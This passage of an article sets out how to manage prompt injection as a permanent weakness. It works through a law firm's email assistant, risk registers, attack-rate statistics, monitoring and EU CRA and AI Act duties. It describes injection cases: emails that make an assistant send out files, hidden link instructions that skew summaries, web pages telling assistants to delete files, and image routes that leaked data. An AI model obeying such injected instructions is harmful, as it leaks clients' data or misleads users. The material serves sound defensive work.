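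Many reports produce both tickets and a register entry. When a stranger's email makes the law firm's assistant send out a lease, the team opens a ticket for each outbound route it can close and a register entry for the assistant's tendency to obey such emails. The tickets and the entry refer to each other. When a ticket closes, the team updates the containment measures listed in the register entry but leaves it open.

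Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific implementation of the attack as a separate vulnerability, much as CWE and CVE do. In the register, prompt injection can be one heading with a line for each exposed system. Further reports of the same weakness in the same assistant add evidence to its existing line, but a newly discovered route out of that assistant still gets its own ticket.

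| Field | Example entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Follows instructions in outside documents |
| Exposed system | Model version, tools and accounts; reads 730,000 outside documents a year |
| Containment in force | Can't delete mail or make payments, but can still send email |
| Measured attack success rate | 0.5%, with the date, model version and set of attacks |
| Risk owner | Managing partner |
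| Review date | Six months away, or sooner if the model, its tools or its data change |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A client's file leaves the firm, the rate passes 1%, or a containment test fails |
| Linked tickets | Assistant's answers load outside images |

The risk owner should be someone with the authority to switch the assistant off. A security engineer can measure the risk but usually can't decide that the firm's lawyers will do without a feature. David C says security teams and risk owners both need to know that no product or appliance will completely remove the risk of prompt injection.

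### Intake, inventory and deadlines

The intake form for an AI finding should record how many times the reporter tried the attack and how many times it worked, so that staff who can't reproduce the attack can tell whether they have tried it often enough. The form should also record the model version, the settings, the documents the model read and the tools it called, because a change in any of these can change the result.

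An ordinary software inventory lists programs and their versions. Fazelnia and colleagues propose an "AI bill of materials" that also records a model's type, creator, training data and software dependencies. For an agent, the team should add the tools it can call, the accounts it uses, whether it keeps a memory, and who can write to the material it reads. The team needs these details to tell which systems a new attack affects.

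Deadlines need the most rethinking. CERT/CC's analysts worried that a CVE number for gradient descent would give organisations a deadline they couldn't meet. A programme can avoid this by setting deadlines for work people can complete. ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives 48 hours as an example target for triaging critical vulnerabilities. The law firm could apply that target to every finding, then allow a week to contain an irreducible weakness or switch off the affected tool, and a month to measure the attack success rate and get the owner's decision.

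### Re-testing when the model changes

A supplier can change the model behind a product without the customer doing anything. *AI in every product*, a briefing from the international law firm CMS, warns that a supplier's update can alter a product's security assumptions overnight. The team should pin the model version where the supplier allows it. Otherwise, it can run a small set of attacks every day to catch unannounced changes.

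Tests of containment have a clear result, because the mail server either blocks a forbidden message or doesn't, but tests of the model produce a rate, and a small sample can easily mislead. Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeeded before an update and the team tries 200 independent attacks afterwards. It has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed if the rate hasn't changed, and a 13% chance even if the rate has doubled. The team needs about 600 attempts without a successful attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%.

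The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. A fixed set lets the team compare one model version with the next, but the supplier may have trained the new version against those attacks, so the team also needs fresh ones at each review. Manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of digital products, will have to do something similar. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, explains that repeating the same tests at intervals isn't enough and that manufacturers must also regularly check whether new threats require new tests.

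A change to the surrounding product can matter more than a new model. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, recommends that manufacturers list what each release changed in interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies. One of its examples is a diagnostics export, a small addition that can expose new data. In an AI assistant, the same feature could give attackers who inject instructions another way to send files out. The attack success rate might stay the same, but each successful attack would do more damage.

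### Monitoring, and responding without a patch

David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal an attempt early. Containment makes this signal clearer. If the firm's assistant has no legitimate reason to email outsiders, every message the mail server blocks is worth investigating.

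Some attacks don't cause a tool call. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a scenario in which a finance analyst asks for a summary of what looks like a trusted news site. The end of the link contains hidden instructions, which the software adds to the prompt, and the summary is misleading or incomplete. No system has been breached and the summary looks reliable. To discover the manipulation later, an investigator would need a record of what the model read.

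Keeping that record creates another risk, because complete logs of a law firm's AI assistant would amount to a second copy of the firm's client correspondence. ENISA advises against logging personal or secret data by default. A workable compromise is to log tool calls, document identifiers and model versions routinely, and to keep the full text for a short period in a store that few people can open. ENISA gives 30 and 90 days as example retention periods. With a 90-day limit, the team may be unable to reconstruct an attack discovered five months after it happened.

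Incident responders normally contain an attack and then install a patch, but after a prompt injection they have to restore the service without one. The law firm's team would first revoke the credentials behind the assistant's tools, which ENISA recommends being able to do quickly. It would then save the malicious email, search other mailboxes for the same text, and delete any instructions the attack had left in the assistant's memory. If the attack had altered a summary, the team would also have to find out who relied on it. Going back to an earlier model version might help if a recent update had made the attack easier, but the earlier version would also follow some injected instructions. It is safer to reconnect a tool only after adding a new limit on what it can do.

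### Disclosure and reports to management

Before publishing a flaw, researchers often give the vendor a fixed period to repair it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that unpatchable weaknesses may need longer periods and coordination among more organisations, especially for open models. A longer wait makes sense while vendors and customers are adding limits, but much less if everyone is waiting for a model that never follows a malicious instruction, because customers remain exposed without knowing it. The parties could agree to publish once a particular containment measure is in place, with a final date in case it never is.

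The vendor's advisory should name the link it changed, which attacks the change stops regardless of input, and which may still work. Microsoft's customers didn't get that information about SearchLeak.

Managers often judge a vulnerability programme by the number of open findings and the average time to fix one. Irreducible weaknesses distort both figures, because they pile up without ever closing and because staff can improve the average by declaring one fixed when it isn't. The team should keep the register of irreducible weaknesses out of those totals and report on it separately. Useful figures include the number of exposed systems, how many of them lack an enforced limit, and how many reviews are overdue. If the report includes an attack success rate, it should also state whether the attacks have changed since the last report. Otherwise, managers may think the product has become safer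 when the attacks were only easier.

### A decision about sending email

The managing partner now has to decide whether the assistant may keep sending email. It reads 730,000 outside documents a year, or 2,000 a day. Suppose that 0.01% of them contain an attack meant to steal client files, and that 0.5% of those attacks succeed. The firm then faces 73 attacks a year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

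1 − 0.995⁷³ ≈ 31%.

A supplier offers a detector that would halve the success rate to 0.25%. The chance of at least one theft in a year would fall to about 17%, and the expected number from 0.37 to 0.18. That is a real improvement, but few law firms would be comfortable with a one-in-six chance each year of losing a client's file.

The firm could instead remove the assistant's ability to send data, by removing its email tool and closing the image and web-address routes that leaked data from Copilot. The chance of theft by this path would then be zero, however many attacks fooled the model. The firm's lawyers would have to send the assistant's drafts themselves.

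False summaries would still be possible, so they need their own line in the register, with an estimate of how often they occur and how much harm they could do.

If the partner wants to keep the email tool, they can start from the risk the firm would tolerate. At a success rate of 0.5%, the annual chance of a theft reaches 5% after about ten attacks. The partner then needs to know only whether the firm is likely to receive more than ten attacks a year, not whether it receives 40 or 73.

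### How many attacks to expect

Even that question is hard to answer. In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI" in monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages at a time. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of the suspicious text, and people checked the results.

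Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks, instructions to favour one business over its competitors, and text meant to keep AI agents off a site. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with instructions for an assistant to delete the user's files. Those attacks were mostly unsophisticated, and they saw no sign that criminals were using published data-theft methods on a large scale.

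Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. At that pace, they would triple in a year. But Google published no absolute rate, so the law firm can't use the study to check its figure of 0.01%. The archive also leaves out most social media, as well as private email, which an attacker can send directly to a firm whose files they want.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) does give a rate. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion pages from the same archive for 3,963 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 0.0008%. This is a twelfth of the share assumed for the law firm, and many of the injections weren't malicious. But the true share could be higher, because a search for known phrases misses attacks worded in other ways.

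The same study tested such injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models that were summarising web pages. Models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. The table applies some of these figures to the firm's 730,000 documents.

| Share of documents with an attack | Success rate | Attacks a year | Chance of at least one theft |
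|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 0.5% | 6 | 3% |
| 0.0008% | 8% | 6 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 73 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 73 | 31% |
| 0.03% | 0.5% | 219 | 67% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 73 | over 99% |
| Any | Any, but the assistant can't send data | Any | 0% by this path |

None of these rows is a forecast, partly because one of the most common injections in the study was an instruction to output random numbers, which is easier to follow than an instruction to steal a file. But the rates range from 3% to over 99%, so the 31% is little to rely on by itself, and the partner has good reason to prefer a control that works in every row.

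Counting attacks in its own mail would give the firm better evidence, though it would take a lot of reading. If staff checked 30,000 randomly chosen documents and found no attacks, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that attacks made up less than about 0.01% of the mail. They might also miss an attack that looked like a normal business request.

The calculation also assumes the attacks succeed or fail independently, but Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their full collection. In the extreme case, all 73 attacks on the firm would use one text that either always works or never does. The chance of any theft would then be 0.5%, but a successful text would cause 73 thefts. The expected number of thefts is 0.37 a year in both cases, so the team should report it alongside the probability.

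### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of sellers

The managing partner can accept a risk to the firm's own business, subject to its duties to clients. A company that sells such an assistant in the EU has less freedom to accept risks. Under the CRA, manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since September 11, 2026, and most of its other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

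Whether the CRA covers an AI product depends partly on how the company supplies it. According to Orrick, software that customers only access remotely usually falls outside the law. A chatbot that people use only through a website may therefore be exempt. The same chatbot sold as a desktop program would probably be covered, along with any cloud service that the manufacturer developed and the program needs to work.

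The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* contain the provision that seems hardest to reconcile with an irreducible weakness. It requires manufacturers, where applicable and on the basis of a risk assessment, to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is well known in the industry, so if the rule is read without those qualifications, it could keep any product that feeds untrusted text to a language model off the market.

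The qualifications make that reading unlikely. A March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says the law counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. It also accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate risk entirely. Under the law's definition, prompt injection isn't exploitable for stealing files through an assistant that can't send data out. Containment can therefore be a better way to put a vulnerability outside that definition than lowering the attack success rate, because an attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts may still be practical.

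The draft is stricter about risks that a manufacturer chooses to accept. The manufacturer can't consider cost, commercial strategy or its own risk tolerance when deciding whether a product is secure enough. If no available measure deals with a risk adequately, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. SCHUTZWERK reports that the final guidance, which the Commission published on July 27, 2026, takes the same position on residual risk. A manufacturer's register entry therefore needs both a signature and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable for the product's users.

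Manufacturers can't solve the problem with a warning either. The draft states that the CRA doesn't provide for transferring risk or responsibility to users, although a manufacturer may genuinely restrict a product to trusted environments. From December 2027, a company selling a covered product in the EU would find it harder to argue, as Cursor did to Mindgard, that customers choose which repositories and outside content to open.

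How regulators will apply these rules to AI remains uncertain. The guidance isn't binding. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that the final version gives manufacturers more flexibility in managing vulnerabilities than the draft did. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the EU had not yet formally recognised any technical standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant.

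### When an injection becomes reportable

The reporting duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities in a manufacturer's product and severe incidents that affect its security. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, so a manufacturer can finish reporting without a complete fix.

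SCHUTZWERK explains that a published exploit doesn't start the 24-hour reporting period if nobody has observed an attacker using it. A researcher's demonstration of a new prompt injection therefore wouldn't normally count as active exploitation, but a criminal's email that made customers' assistants send out files probably would. Legally, the manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation when an initial assessment establishes it with reasonable certainty.

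That test depends on good logs. The EU's reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the manufacturer needs its own evidence of the time. CMS suggests that companies decide in advance who would file a report at 3:00 a.m. on a Sunday. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before it began. Breaches of the CRA can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

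*Product Risks Today* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, describes new EU liability rules for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update. No update can make a language model immune to prompt injection, but one could remove an unnecessary tool or close a route for data to leave the system. A claimant could reasonably ask why the manufacturer hadn't supplied such an update.

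### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which include models that filter job applications but usually not general email assistants. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a CV fits its description of an input designed to make a model err.

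The article requires measures suited to the circumstances and the risks, which need not make a system immune to attack. A provider of a CV screener could point to tests with new attacks, a check for hidden text and human review of rejected candidates. It would find it harder to defend a product that rejected people automatically and kept no record of the model's input.

The AI Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A provider should check the current text for the date that applies to its system. A high-risk product that the CRA covers can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the CRA's essential requirements, if its declaration of conformity shows the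 required level of protection. The Commission has said it may publish separate guidance on how the two laws fit together.

### NIST, ETSI and OWASP

Official guidance supports most parts of the two-track programme, though none of it uses the word "irreducible". NIST's guide to patch management covers assets that nobody can patch and advises organisations to isolate them or protect them in other ways. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for organisations to document the risks that remain for customers and users, and to be ready to deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended. The register records residual risks and withdrawal conditions for these purposes.

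David C's recommendations follow ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard on the security of AI systems. The standard calls on developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. It also calls for contingency plans where developers can't provide an update.

OWASP advises treating outside content as untrusted and filtering it for known injection patterns. A rephrased attack can get past the filter, so the register should list filtering as a mitigation, not as containment.

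### The register as a place to park problems

The strongest objection to a permanent register is that people could use it to avoid work. Vendors have already excused fixable flaws as somebody else's problem or as intended behaviour. A team could similarly move a difficult ticket into the register, where it would no longer count as overdue.

That is a good reason to make entry difficult. The person responsible for a repair shouldn't be the one who declares it impossible. Someone else should check the team's answers to the sorting questions. If a repair is possible but expensive, the finding stays in the ticket system and becomes overdue like any other.

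ENISA's playbook takes a similar approach to flaws in general. It tells developers to design out whole classes of vulnerability where feasible, and to test for and contain the rest. Before each release, any residual risk the company has accepted must have an owner and a review or expiry date.

A review date achieves little if the owner can renew the entry with one click. The firm can help enforce the date by making the credentials for the assistant's tools expire on the same day. If nobody carries out the review, the assistant loses its tools, which inconveniences the firm but doesn't leave its clients exposed. The reviewer should also have to attach the results of a test with new attacks and a note on any designs that have appeared since the last decision.

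An owner under commercial pressure may still approve the same risk every six months. Management can count how often an entry is renewed without any change in containment, and send the third such renewal to somebody more senior. Some owners will get around these rules. But closing the ticket as fixed would hide the weakness completely, and leaving it overdue among hundreds of others would teach staff to ignore overdue tickets.
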